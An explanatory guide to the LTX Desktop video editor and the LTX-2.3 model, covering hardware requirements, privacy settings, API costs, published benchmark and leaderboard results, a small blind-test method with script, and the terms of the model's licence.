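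One of LTX's setup guides nevertheless included the line "Open your laptop. Generate video." No laptop's built-in graphics card met the requirement at the time, since the mobile RTX 5090 has only 24 GB.

LTX Desktop couldn't do everything locally, even on a suitable computer. The early documentation lists Retake as a paid API feature and gives no local alternative. Someone with an RTX 5090 could therefore generate a clip for free, but had to upload it and pay to regenerate two seconds of it. The app also had to encode each prompt, either on LTX's servers, which the documentation recommended, or with a text encoder that the user downloaded separately.

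The claim was therefore accurate for generating and editing clips on one expensive kind of computer, after an extra download. It was wrong for Retake, and it didn't apply to most people who might have read the launch post.

### How the requirements changed

The first improvement came within a month. On 3 April, dx8152 (2026), who develops an add-on for the app, reported that version 1.0.3 could run on cards with 12 GB of VRAM. In dx8152's test, memory use for a ten-second clip at 720p peaked at 13 GB, so a 12 GB card would need a smaller clip or more offloading.

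Version 1.0.3 saved VRAM by offloading. According to dx8152, it did this on every computer, which slowed cards that already had enough VRAM. The add-on therefore lets users choose how much VRAM the app uses. dx8152 recommends using all of it on cards with 24 GB or more. Users with smaller cards, down to about 10 GB, can make up the difference with 64 GB of system memory.

LTX later lowered its own threshold to 16 GB. Its release notes don't mention the change, but it must have come between April and October. LTX said only that local generation "may work" at that level and still recommended 32 GB. By then LTX also had official Linux builds, with the same requirements as the Windows ones.

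The largest change came with version 1.3.0, which generates video locally on Macs for the first time and raises the minimum memory for Nvidia cards to 24 GB. LTX's release notes describe a major update on 9 October 2026 without giving its version number, but its features match those of 1.3.0.

| Version | Windows | Linux | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 2026 | 32 GB of VRAM | No official version | API only |
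| Before 1.3.0 | 16 GB "may work", 32 GB recommended | Same as Windows | API only |
| 1.3.0, October 2026 | 24 GB, 32 GB recommended | Same as Windows | 48 GB of memory, or 32 GB with limits |

A Mac's processor and graphics share one pool of memory, so these figures are for the whole computer. A Mac with 32 GB can generate only 540p clips of up to five seconds. Local generation also needs macOS 26, while the editor runs on macOS 14. The official requirements don't cover Macs with 24 GB. Macs with less than 24 GB, and all Intel Macs, can generate only through the API.

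People with 16 GB cards may have lost local generation in this update. On hardware below the new minimum, the app shows a "Coming soon to your device" notice instead. The app checks for updates automatically and installs them when the user quits, so a 16 GB card that worked in September could have stopped working in the app after a restart. The switch to LTX-2.5 may explain the higher minimum, though that model has the same number of parameters as LTX-2.3.

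Several of LTX's help pages still give the 16 GB figure and say that Macs can't generate locally. The app's download page has the current requirements.

### Community versions for smaller computers

Because the app's code is open, other developers can publish modified copies, known as forks. One fork, *LTX Desktop MPS*, offered local generation on Macs before LTX supported it. It required an M3 chip or later and at least 32 GB of memory, with 64 GB recommended.

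Another fork connects the editor to WanGP, a community program for running video models on small graphics cards, and is advertised as needing only 6 GB of VRAM. The model is no smaller, so running it on such a card means moving much of it out of VRAM. CrePal's *LTX 2.3 Desktop App Review* describes the fork on a laptop with 8 GB of VRAM as slower than the official app and limited to 720p.

That may be an acceptable trade for someone with an 8 GB card who wants a timeline and free generation. However, 6 GB is only the minimum needed to run at all, and a film needs many takes. Users of a fork also depend on its developer to add fixes and features from the official version.

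### What leaves the computer

In API mode, the model runs on LTX's servers, so the app must send prompts there, along with any photographs, recordings or video that the request uses.

In local mode, the graphics card generates the clip, but LTX recommends letting its servers encode the prompt. This is free, saves memory on the card and speeds up generation. With this setup, LTX receives the text of every prompt, which may include dialogue and plot from a film in production. ScriptByAI's statement that prompts "never leave your machine" is true only for people who have installed the local text encoder.

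Optional features contact other companies:

| What the app sends | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | LTX | Local mode with remote text encoding |
| Prompts, images, sound and video | LTX | API mode |
| Requests for still images | fal | API mode, if the user has added a fal key |
| Prompt context and video frames | Google | Gemini prompt suggestions, if the user has added a Gemini key |
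| App version, platform and a random installation ID | LTX | By default, until the user turns analytics off |
| Requests for models and updates | Hugging Face and GitHub | First run, and update checks when online |

The fal and Gemini entries come from the early documentation, so the current version may handle those features differently. The Gemini option can send frames from the user's footage to Google even when the video model runs locally.

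LTX Desktop appears to collect only limited analytics. According to its *Telemetry* document, it does not collect prompts, generated content, file paths or location data derived from the user's internet address. The code that sends the data is in a single public file, `electron/analytics.ts`, so programmers can check this.

To keep everything local on suitable hardware, a user can take these steps:

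1. Turn off analytics during setup, an option that version 1.3.0 added. To do it before the app starts for the first time, create a file called `app_state.json` in the app's data folder, containing the line below.
2. Let the model downloads finish, then download the local text encoder under Settings > General.
3. Leave "Generate With API" off, and don't enter keys for LTX, fal or Gemini.
4. Disconnect the computer from the internet and generate a test clip.

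```
{ "analyticsEnabled": false }
```

The last step is the most useful because it tests everything at once. LTX says local generation and timeline editing both work offline after setup. If the test clip fails, the app probably still depends on remote text encoding. Keeping the computer offline also prevents automatic updates. Controlling the app from a phone requires a local network. The footage then travels over that network but doesn't have to reach the internet.

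### What API mode costs

The app has no subscription. In API mode, each generation and each Retake uses credits, which the user buys in advance. Text encoding is free even in API mode. LTX lists current rates in its guide to buying API credits.

Every take uses credits, even if the user discards it, so five versions of the violinist clip use five times as many credits as one. The batch queue makes it easy to order many clips at once, and LTX also offers an automatic top-up that buys more credits when the balance runs low. Before combining the two, it helps to work out what a full queue will cost.

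People whose computers can generate video locally may still prefer the API when they need several clips quickly, since LTX's servers can generate them at the same time. In versions before 1.3.0, the switch for using the API is under Settings > General > Videos Generation. Turning it off returns the app to free local generation.

Local generation uses very little electricity. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so a clip that takes a minute, as in Hippotes's 8-bit test, uses about 0.01 kilowatt-hours, which costs a fifth of a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the cost is the card. Assuming a round 50 cents per API clip, the RTX 5090's original price would pay for about 4,000 clips. Someone who makes a few clips a month would take decades to make that many, while a studio that generates 100 takes a day would need six weeks.

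## Judging its quality and speed

Lightricks's published evaluations are of LTX-2, the version before LTX-2.3. They are still relevant because both versions share a two-stream design, but they date from late 2025, and many competing models are newer.

HaCohen and colleagues had people compare clips from LTX-2 with clips from the open model Ovi and the closed services Veo 3 and Sora 2, judging realism, sound quality and synchronisation. Their paper reports that LTX-2 clearly beat Ovi and scored about as well as the two services, but it omits the number of viewers, the prompts and the share of votes. These details matter most for the claim about Veo 3 and Sora 2, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If one model loses to another by 20 to 30 in 50 comparisons, the two may still be equally good, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

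The paper also cites rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that asks people to choose between two clips without telling them which model made each. On 6 November 2025, LTX-2 ranked third for image-to-video and fourth for text-to-video, ahead of Sora 2 Pro. This is better evidence because outsiders ran the comparison, but the clips were silent. Lightricks noted in its announcement that the order could change as votes and models were added.

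### What "18 times faster" means

HaCohen and colleagues timed one denoising step of LTX-2 and of Wan 2.2-14B, an open model from Alibaba that generates video without sound. Both ran on an Nvidia H100 and generated 121 frames at 720p with guidance off. LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds and Wan took 22.30 seconds, about 18 times as long. LTX-2 was faster mainly because it compresses video more.

A finished clip takes many such passes. Multiplying the two measured times by plausible numbers of passes gives very different comparisons:

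| Model and settings | Passes | Denoising time |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2, distilled to 8 steps | 8 | 10 seconds |
| LTX-2, 30 steps with all guidance | 120 | 2 minutes 26 seconds |
| Wan 2.2, if distilled to 4 steps | 4 | 1 minute 29 seconds |
| Wan 2.2, 40 steps with text guidance | 80 | 29 minutes 44 seconds |

LTX-2 is 18 times as fast as Wan only when both models make the same number of passes, and there is no evidence that they reach the same quality that way. Distilled LTX-2 is about 180 times as fast as Wan with 40 guided steps, but fully guided LTX-2 would be slower than a Wan distilled to 4 steps.

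The times also leave out loading the model, encoding the prompt and decoding the result. Hippotes timed the 8-bit version of LTX-2.3 itself on an RTX 5090 at 61 seconds for a whole five-second clip, or about 12 seconds of waiting for each second of video. That figure is more useful to a home user. A fair speed comparison between two models would time each at settings where viewers find the clips equally good, which neither Lightricks nor Hippotes did.

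### How programs score a clip

Independent researchers have tested LTX-2.3 directly, mostly with programs as judges, because people take too long to watch thousands of clips. These are the most common measures:

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | Networks trained on people's ratings score the frames | Wrong or missing events |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | A network trained on listeners' ratings scores the sound | Whether it is the sound the prompt asked for |
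| Word error rate | A speech recogniser transcribes the clip and a program counts the mistakes | Who is speaking, and in what tone |
| LSE-C (lip-sync confidence) | A network compares the mouth with the speech at many time shifts | A constant delay |
| ImageBind similarity | A network turns picture and sound into lists of numbers and compares them | Timing |
| DeSync | A network estimates how far apart picture and sound are in time | Whether the sound comes from the right object |

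Word error rate is the easiest to interpret. If the violinist under the railway bridge is meant to say "That was the last one" but leaves out "one", one word in five is missing and the rate is 20%. The recogniser's own mistakes also count, so even perfect speech may not score zero.

LSE-C is easy to confuse with a measure of delay. It is high when one time shift between the sound and the lips fits much better than the others, whichever shift that is. A clip in which every word arrives a tenth of a second late can therefore score well, and only measuring the delay itself will reveal the problem.

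Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamX-Creator 1.0*, used all of these measures to compare LTX-2.3 with MiniMax H3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and with a smaller model of their own. They work at Alibaba. Their test set, Verse-Bench, has two groups of general scenes and one of people speaking. The last column shows their model after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | LTX-2.3 (22 billion parameters) | MiniMax H3 (33 billion) | DreamX-Creator (7 billion) |
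|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 0.629 | 0.643 | 0.657 |
| Audio production quality | 6.72 | 7.01 | 6.41 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 11.1% | 16.2% | 12.3% |
| LSE-C | 7.68 | 8.74 | 7.84 |
| ImageBind similarity | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.268 |
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.135 |

LTX-2.3 made fewer speech errors than DreamX-Creator and MiniMax H3, getting about one word in nine wrong. Its sound was better than DreamX-Creator's but not as good as MiniMax H3's. Its pictures scored slightly lower than those of both other models.

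The researchers were testing their own product and call the comparison preliminary. They had also trained it with a reward for synchronisation, which lowered its DeSync score from 0.190 to 0.135. I would put more weight on the measures where their model lost, since they had no reason to exaggerate its losses.

Two other results in the same paper show how much the timing scores can differ from what people notice. The first involves a refiner, a network that sharpens DreamX-Creator's picture without changing the sound. Its designers meant it to preserve the motion, yet it made DeSync 28% worse, raising it from 0.135 to 0.173. Either the refiner shifted some movements slightly or the network behind DeSync reacts to sharpness as well as timing.

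The second is a blind study in which people compared DreamX-Creator with other models, but not with LTX-2.3. DreamX-Creator had half the timing error of MiniMax H3 as measured by DeSync, yet viewers chose MiniMax H3 more often for the match between picture and sound. They may have cared more about whether a sound suited the scene, where MiniMax H3 also scores better on ImageBind. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit the flaws of a synchronisation score, and recommend checking the score on clips with deliberately shifted sound.

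### Strong timing, weaker pictures

*CAST-BENCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested LTX-2.3 against a wider range of models, including closed services. It has 900 prompts in nine categories of sound, such as speech, animals and instruments. Each prompt comes with a list of which subject should make which sound and when. Twelve models made three attempts at each of the 439 single-shot prompts, generating clips of about ten seconds. Specialised programs measured qualities such as timing, and two AI models assessed the rest by answering questions such as whether a requested sound was present.

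LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 both scored 73.6 out of 100 overall, sharing sixth place. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 78.1, and Ovi last with 62.3. The individual scores are more useful than the total:

| Aspect | Measure | LTX-2.3 | Its rank of 12 | LTX-2.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Visual quality | 0.828 | 10 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Picture | Faces stay the same | 29.8 | 11 | 48.3 | 64.9 |
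| Picture | Requested lettering is correct | 0.703 | 7 | 0.650 | 0.921 |
| Sound | Production quality | 6.67 | 7 | 6.99 | 7.12 |
| Sound | Requested sounds are present | 0.698 | 3 | 0.682 | 0.715 |
| Synchronisation | Lip-sync delay (lower is better) | 1.11 | 2 | 3.15 | 0.83 |
| Synchronisation | Mouth shapes fit the speech | 5.09 | 1 | 3.77 | 5.09 |
| Synchronisation | Delay between action and sound (lower is better) | 0.183 | 3 | 0.294 | 0.148 |
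| Prompt-following | Subjects match the description | 0.859 | 8 | 0.878 | 0.938 |
| Prompt-following | The right person says each line | 7.86 | 3 | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Physical plausibility | Natural, complete motion | 0.911 | 5 | 0.896 | 0.983 |

LTX-2.3 had the best match between mouth shapes and speech of all twelve models, and only Veo 3.1 had a smaller lip-sync delay. It averaged 75.2 over eight measures of sound and alignment, close to Seedance 2.0's 76.3. It was well behind on the visual measures, at 84.1 against 94.6.

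This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which improved the sound of LTX-2.3 much more than its picture. But they compared the model with a retrained version of itself, while Liu and colleagues compared it with rivals. Sound can have the most room for improvement and still be the model's strongest point against its competitors. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the sound also scored high for timing and for including the right sounds, but only average for production quality.

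LTX-2.3 is known to give lines to the wrong character, but this looks less unusual beside the other models tested. Only Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 did better at matching speakers to lines. The researchers call speech by several people one of the field's main unsolved problems.

LTX-2.5 got the same total. It scored higher for picture quality, steady faces and clean sound, but lower for lip-sync. It also scored slightly lower for lettering, although Lightricks advertises more legible lettering as an improvement. Someone who mainly makes talking characters may have a reason to stay with LTX-2.3, although this is only one benchmark.

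Liu and colleagues ranked multi-shot clips separately and left out LTX-2.3, which can't generate them. LTX-2.5 came last of the nine models, scoring 56.1 against 73.2 for Seedance 2.5, and had the lowest score for producing the requested number of shots.

Three people also rated clips as a check on the automatic scores. For single-shot clips, agreement was 0.83 overall, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. It was 0.87 for matching speakers to lines, 0.77 for the delay between action and sound, and only 0.60 for plausible motion, so LTX-2.3's fifth place for motion is less certain than its speech results.

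### Prompts and physics

A harder test of whether a model understands events is to leave the outcome out of the prompt. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-VBench*, did this with scientific processes. Their prompts describe a starting situation, and the model has to work out what happens next. Specialists in each subject then rated the clips from 1 to 5. On the 150 prompts that all 16 models received, LTX-2.3 had the lowest average:

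| Rated by specialists, 1 to 5 | LTX-2 | LTX-2.3 | Best of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 3.13 | 2.66 | 3.76 |
| Consistency over time | 2.74 | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| Following the prompt | 1.48 | 1.70 | 3.37 |
| Correct science | 1.12 | 1.18 | 3.06 |
| Average | 2.12 | 1.92 | 3.18 |

LTX-2.3 scored close to the minimum for correct science, but no open model did much better. The best of them, MiniMax H3, scored 1.54. LTX-2.3 followed prompts better than LTX-2, which is consistent with its larger text connectors.

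The drop in picture quality is harder to explain. The researchers asked both LTX models for 15-second clips at 1536 by 1024 pixels, which is demanding, but equally so for both. They used the distilled version of LTX-2 and don't specify which checkpoint of LTX-2.3 they ran. They also kept each model's default configuration, so if they used Diffusers, unsuitable guidance values may have lowered LTX-2.3's quality. The prompts averaged around 40 words, much shorter than the detailed descriptions Lightricks recommends. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite the prompts in more concrete terms for two other open models, those models' scores for correct science rose by 23% and 52%.

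The automatic measure did not detect the poor picture quality. It combines six standard scores for qualities such as sharpness and smooth motion, converted to the same scale of 1 to 5. LTX-2.3 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.1 both scored 3.96, although the specialists rated their picture quality 2.66 and 3.75 respectively. All 16 models scored between 3.79 and 4.12 on the automatic measure, so it barely distinguished them.

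*MechVerse* (Jain, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with gears, hinges and linkages. It tested a model listed as "LTX-2 (22B)". LTX-2.3 is the same size, but the paper never mentions that version, so it is unclear whether the results apply to it. The model scored over 99% for smooth motion, but an AI judge that scored videos on following instructions, physics and common sense gave it a total of 6.31. The best model, Kling 3, got 7.66, and Lightricks's older LTX-Video got 6.57.

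The AI judge is not very reliable either. It tended to give higher scores as the machines became more complex, while six human raters gave lower ones. Jain and colleagues think it gives high scores to videos that look plausible as a whole, even when a small part turns the wrong way. For instructional or engineering videos, someone who knows the mechanism should check every clip.

### Where viewers rank it

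Blind votes avoid many of these problems, because people judge the clip as a whole. Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

```
A's expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))
```

Equal ratings mean 50%, a lead of 50 points means 57%, and a lead of 200 means 76%.

In June 2026, LTX-2.3 was still the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, but it ranked only 18th (Fast) and 19th (Pro) of 23 models overall. Fast and Pro are the two versions that LTX sells through its API. They scored 47 and 54 points higher than the corresponding versions of LTX-2, which means viewers would prefer LTX-2.3 about 57% of the time. On the ranking without sound, LTX-2.3 Fast and LTX-2 Fast were practically tied, with 1,125 and 1,130 points.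 Voters therefore noticed an improvement mostly in the sound, although Lightricks had also promised sharper pictures.

MiniMax H3 arrived in July and changed the comparison. These are the ratings for video with sound from late November, for text-to-video in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* and for image-to-video in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*:

| Model | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
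|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1,159 | 1,133 |
| Pika H3 Flex | 1,124 | not listed |
| Hyperflow H3 | not listed | 1,120 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 939 | 912 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 938 | 911 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 885 | 840 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 836 | 832 |

LTX-2.3 is last on both lists. By the formula, viewers would choose LTX-2.3 Pro over MiniMax H3 in about 17% of text-to-video comparisons, and over LTX-2.5 Fast in about 42%. The ratings have margins of error of roughly 15 points, far too small to change the order of the three families. The two versions of LTX-2.3 are too close to rank on image-to-video, but Pro has a real lead on text-to-video.

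The latest comparison that includes closed services is from late October. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the two LTX-2.5 entries ranked 19th and 21st of 23 image-to-video models, and the two LTX-2.3 entries ranked 22nd and 23rd. LTX-2.3 Pro scored 903 points and Veo 3.1 scored 1,028, so LTX-2.3 Pro would win about a third of comparisons between them. MiniMax H3, which also has open weights, scored 1,140 and was level with the leading closed services, including Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, so open weights alone don't explain LTX-2.3's low ranking.

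Ratings from different lists are not comparable. LTX-2.3 Pro had 958 points in June and 885 in November, but the model did not get worse. The company that publishes the ratings had changed the scale, the prompts and the set of rivals, and had replaced public voters with evaluators it selected.

These votes also contradict Liu and colleagues' totals, in which LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 tie, because viewers clearly prefer LTX-2.5. Perhaps they care more about an attractive picture and a steady face than about a lip-sync delay of a few frames, or perhaps the prompts contain less speech.

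A rating is only part of choosing a model to run at home. MiniMax H3's 33 billion parameters take up 66 GB at 16 bits and 33 GB at 8 bits, just too much for a 32 GB card without offloading. According to Zhu and colleagues, only its base model, which generates at 768p, can be downloaded, and its 2K upscaling runs only online. LTX-2.3 comes with its own upscalers. Voters also judged clips from the developers' own servers, so a heavily quantised copy at home may do worse than its rating suggests.

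### A small test of your own

A home test can compare any two options, such as LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 or an 8-bit file and a 4-bit one, using the reader's own prompts, graphics card and settings, which no public ranking does. One evening is enough for a useful test.

Twelve prompts are enough, two of each kind below. They should resemble the clips the reader wants to make and stay the same after the first results come in.

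| Kind of prompt | Question for each pair of clips |
|---|---|
| One person says a short line | In which clip do the lips fit the words better? |
| Two people speak in turn | In which clip does the right person say each line? |
| A hammer hits an anvil | In which clip does the sound fall on the blow? |
| Someone talks beside a busy road | In which clip are both the voice and the traffic audible? |
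| Someone turns around and walks away | In which clip do the face and hands stay intact? |
| A glass fills with water | In which clip does the water behave like water? |

The fourth kind is included because Liu and colleagues found that models often drop background sound when someone speaks. They also found that models cut off lines that are too long and add unrequested speech after lines that are too short, so the spoken lines should fit the clip's length.

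Each option generates every prompt with the same three seeds, which makes 72 clips. At about a minute each, as in Hippotes's test, that takes a little over an hour. Two quantised files of the same model should produce nearly the same scene from the same seed, so differences in detail are easy to see. Different models don't produce matching scenes from a shared seed, so for them the three seeds only prevent one lucky clip from deciding the result.

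The clips need the same length, frame size and volume, because louder sound tends to seem better. The following Python script then hides which model made which clip. It expects files such as `old/p01_s1.mp4` and `new/p01_s1.mp4`:

```
import csv, random, shutil
from pathlib import Path

Path("blind").mkdir(exist_ok=True)
pairs = [(p, s) for p in range(1, 13) for s in range(1, 4)]
random.shuffle(pairs)

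with open("key.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    key = csv.writer(f)
    for n, (p, s) in enumerate(pairs, 1):
        models = ["old", "new"]
        random.shuffle(models)
        for side, m in zip("AB", models):
            shutil.copy(f"{m}/p{p:02}_s{s}.mp4", f"blind/{n:02}{side}.mp4")
        key.writerow([n, p, s, *models])
```

The viewer watches `01A` and `01B`, answers the question for that prompt, notes which clip is better overall, and goes on to the next pair. Ideally the viewer is someone who didn't generate the clips. Nobody opens `key.csv` until the end.

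Writing down the questions beforehand can bring non-specialists' ratings closer to those of specialists. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.74 when the non-specialists saw only the prompt and the clip, and 0.83 when they also had a written guide to what each score meant.

It is also worth checking whether the viewer can hear a timing error at all. This command delays the sound of a clip by a fifth of a second:

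```
ffmpeg -i clip.mp4 -af "adelay=200:all=1" -c:v copy late.mp4
```

If the viewer can't pick out the delayed copy from the original, their answers about synchronisation don't mean much.

The results can be counted by prompt, with the model that wins at least two of a prompt's three pairs winning that prompt. Two equally good models would split the 12 prompts 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, so a 10 to 2 score is good evidence of a real difference, but an 8 to 4 score isn't.

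A test this small can only detect large differences. If viewers prefer MiniMax H3 to LTX-2.3 as strongly as the November ratings imply, twelve prompts will probably show it. The gap between LTX-2.3 Pro and LTX-2.5 is much smaller, and detecting it reliably would take over 300 independent comparisons. If the result is close, the reader may as well choose the option that is faster or fits more easily on the graphics card.

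## Checking the licence, the training data and the limits on misuse

Anyone who wants to use LTX-2.3 has to find out whether they may, because Lightricks restricts its use even though it calls the model open source. The restrictions don't apply to the LTX Desktop editor's code, which anyone may use for any purpose, as is normal for open source.

### Which parts are open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that reviews software licences, has maintained the standard definition of "open source" since 1998. A licence that meets it lets everyone use, change and share the code, and may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. In October 2024 the OSI added a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights and the code for training and running the model on open terms, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build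 a substantially equivalent system. They do not always have to publish the data itself.

| Part | Can people download it? | Terms | Open source by the OSI's definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX Desktop, the editor's code | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Code for running and fine-tuning the model | Yes | LTX-2 Community License | No |
| Weights | Yes | LTX-2 Community License | No |
| Gemma 3, the text encoder | Yes | Google's Gemma terms | No |
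| Training data | No | None | No |

Apache 2.0 lets a company of any size modify and sell the editor. It doesn't cover the model that the editor downloads, so a large company could build a product on the editor's code and still need a paid licence to generate video with the model. The two licences are easy to confuse. LTX says on its page of facts for AI assistants that the model's licence is "not Apache 2.0".

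Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026) defines "LTX-2" to include the code for running the model, even though it looks like ordinary open-source code on GitHub. The definition also includes the training code, documentation and tutorials. Google places separate restrictions on Gemma 3. LTX-2.5 has a newer encoder, and LTX advertises that version as having fewer restrictive third-party dependencies.

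LTX's *Getting Started with the Open Model* says the model is open source, but then qualifies this. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, classes its copy of the LTX-2 licence as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the terms are proprietary but there is no charge. It had classed Lightricks' *LTXV Open Weights License* (2025), which covered an earlier model, as "Source-available". That licence described large companies as "eligible" for a paid licence, while the current one requires them to get one.

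The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that grades models on 14 aspects of openness, has assessed LTX-Video but not LTX-2.3. It credits Lightricks with publishing weights and training code, but found no description of the data sources, no datasheet and no OSI-approved licence. (The entry also mistakenly describes LTX-Video as an Alibaba model, so it isn't free of errors.)

The training data is the least open part of LTX-2.3. Open Source For You's *Lightricks Launches LTX-2 to Democratise 4K AI Video Production* (2025) reported that the company had released "datasets" along with its tools. If so, they were probably samples for fine-tuning. "Open weights" is the accurate description of LTX-2.3 because its licence excludes the training data, and anyone who wanted to rebuild the model from scratch would not know which videos to collect.

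### What the licence allows and forbids

The LTX-2.3 download page carries the Community License dated 5 January 2026, which applies to every version of LTX-2 released under it since then. Lightricks has also published an *LTX-2 Open Weights License 0.X* (2026) with the same date, which is meant to cover versions going back to October 2025. The licence that comes with the files is the safer one to follow.

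The licence lets most individuals and small companies use the model commercially without paying, modify it, share copies and host it for others. Lightricks claims no rights in the clips they make. An attachment to the licence lists 20 forbidden uses, so Farbman was overstating when he told Globes that a company with less than $10 million in revenue can use the model "for any purpose".

**The revenue threshold.** An organisation needs a paid licence once its annual revenue reaches $10 million, including the revenue of all its subsidiaries, affiliates and other companies under common control. LTX confirms in its licensing FAQ that the threshold applies to total revenue, not just revenue from the model. When LTX-2 came out, GamesBeat gave the limit as $10 million in "annual recurring revenue", and LTX still uses that term on some of its pages. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so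 an animation studio that earns $12 million a year from one-off commissions might have none, but it would still be over the limit in the licence.

**The price of a breach.** A large company that uses the model commercially without paying owes the missed fees plus damages of twice that amount. If the fee would have been $40,000 a year and the company used the model for two years, it would owe:

```
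missed fees:   2 × $40,000   =  $80,000
damages:       2 × $80,000   = $160,000
total:                         $240,000
```

Lightricks determines the fee, and the loser of any dispute pays the winner's reasonable legal costs. The licence describes the doubled sum as a reasonable estimate of Lightricks's losses. New York law governs the agreement, and New York courts can refuse to enforce damages that amount to a penalty. A company might therefore succeed in challenging the doubling, but it would still owe the fees.

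Anyone who distributes a derivative of the model must use the same licence. Derivatives include LoRAs, other fine-tuned weights, and new models trained on LTX-2's output to perform similarly, even if they contain none of the original weights. People can keep a LoRA private, but they may not claim exclusive ownership of it in a way that would restrict the rights the licence grants, so LTX is rather loose in saying that a customer "owns" a fine-tuned model.

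A separate clause covers machine-learning models that don't imitate LTX-2. Users may not train these models on LTX-2's output for commercial purposes. A security company would break this rule if it used generated clips of people falling to train a fall detector for sale, but a university could train the same detector for non-commercial research.

**Competing products.** A company needs a separate licence, whatever its revenue, to use LTX-2.3 in anything that "directly competes" with Lightricks's products, which include an API and a browser-based video studio. A start-up with no revenue could therefore need permission to offer video generation through a website, even though another section of the licence allows hosting the model as a service. The two sections are compatible if hosting is allowed only for products unlike Lightricks's own, but the licence doesn't define direct competition.

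**Military and other banned uses.** The licence forbids use for the military, weapons development and "nuclear industries", which would seem to include training videos for civilian nuclear power stations. It also forbids medical advice and generating information for use in law enforcement or asylum decisions. Another clause bans using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and "disparage", taken literally, would rule out much political satire.

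Lightricks can end the licence immediately by written notice after any breach, with no time allowed to fix it. The user must then stop using the model, delete all copies and derivatives, and notify everyone they distributed them to. The licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone, claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's intellectual property. A photographer who uses the model and finds their own work in the training data would therefore have to give up the model to sue.

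One section of the licence sends all disputes to the courts of New York County, while another sends them to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Copies of the licence also differ on when one company controls another. The Hugging Face copy sets the threshold at 50% ownership "or more", while ScanCode's copy sets it at more than 50%, so an exact half share counts as control only in the Hugging Face copy.

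### A freelancer, a subsidiary and a university

Suppose a freelance video maker earns $60,000 a year and uses LTX-2.3 at home to make an advertisement for a supermarket chain. The freelancer pays nothing because their income is far below the $10 million threshold. The supermarket earns far more than that, but it probably needs no licence, because the payment rule applies to organisations that use the model or a derivative and the supermarket receives only a finished clip. If the freelancer also trains a LoRA of the chain's mascot and hands over the file, the supermarket would need a paid licence to generate with it, because the LoRA is a derivative.

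LTX says in its help centre that people own what they generate, but warns that many countries may not grant copyright in purely AI-generated work. The supermarket might therefore be unable to stop a rival from copying the clip. A contract for the work should not promise exclusive rights that the freelancer may not have. Wherever a user places the clip, the licence also requires a notice that it is machine-generated.

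If a media group with revenue of $500 million owns 60% of a studio that earns $2 million a year, the studio counts as part of the group and is over the threshold. If the group owned 20% and had no power to direct the studio's management, only the studio's own revenue would count. If the group owned exactly 50%, the studio would have to pay under the Hugging Face copy of the licence, and also under the ScanCode copy if the group could direct its management.

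The studio could also use LTX's API, which charges per generation and has no revenue threshold, or limit its use of the model to internal work. On the model's discussion page, in *Clarification about small internal previs / R&D usage*, centerV asked about a larger company where four or five people would use the model for rough drafts of shots that stayed inside the company. The first reply referred the question to the licensing team. A later one read, "Generally? No, internal work like that would not require a license."

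That is more lenient than the licence, under which a large organisation needs to pay "in order to use" the model. LTX's summary is also narrower than the licence, mentioning only companies that build the model into commercial products or production environments. The studio should get an answer about its own case in writing, because a general reply in a forum would do little to protect it against a claim for triple the fee. If it has to pay, LTX offers a fixed price or a charge per generation, after a 30-day pilot.

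Public universities often have budgets well over $10 million, and the licence has no exception for them. In *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*, HS. Choi asked about a Japanese public university's research project, which would run the model locally and not redistribute its output. The LTX team replied that the project could go ahead without a paid licence, whatever the university's budget. Choi then explained that participants in a supervised study would type prompts themselves, and the team said its answer still applied.

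The team also said its answer would change if the project moved into production, earned revenue directly or indirectly, let end users interact with the model, or trained a model for commercial use. A university spin-off would therefore need to check again. A research group that wants to publish sample clips with a paper might need to as well, because the team approved a project with "no redistribution of outputs". LTX seems unlikely to object to a few clips in a paper, but its reply does not cover them.

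### What Lightricks trained it on

HaCohen and colleagues' paper on LTX-2 covers the training data in one short paragraph and a description of the captions. They used a subset of the LTX-Video dataset, choosing clips with "significant and informative" sound. Lightricks had described that dataset as publicly available data supplemented with licensed material. Neither description gives a source, a number of hours or the proportion that was licensed.

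"Publicly available" means only that people can access the material. A video on a public website is usually still under copyright.

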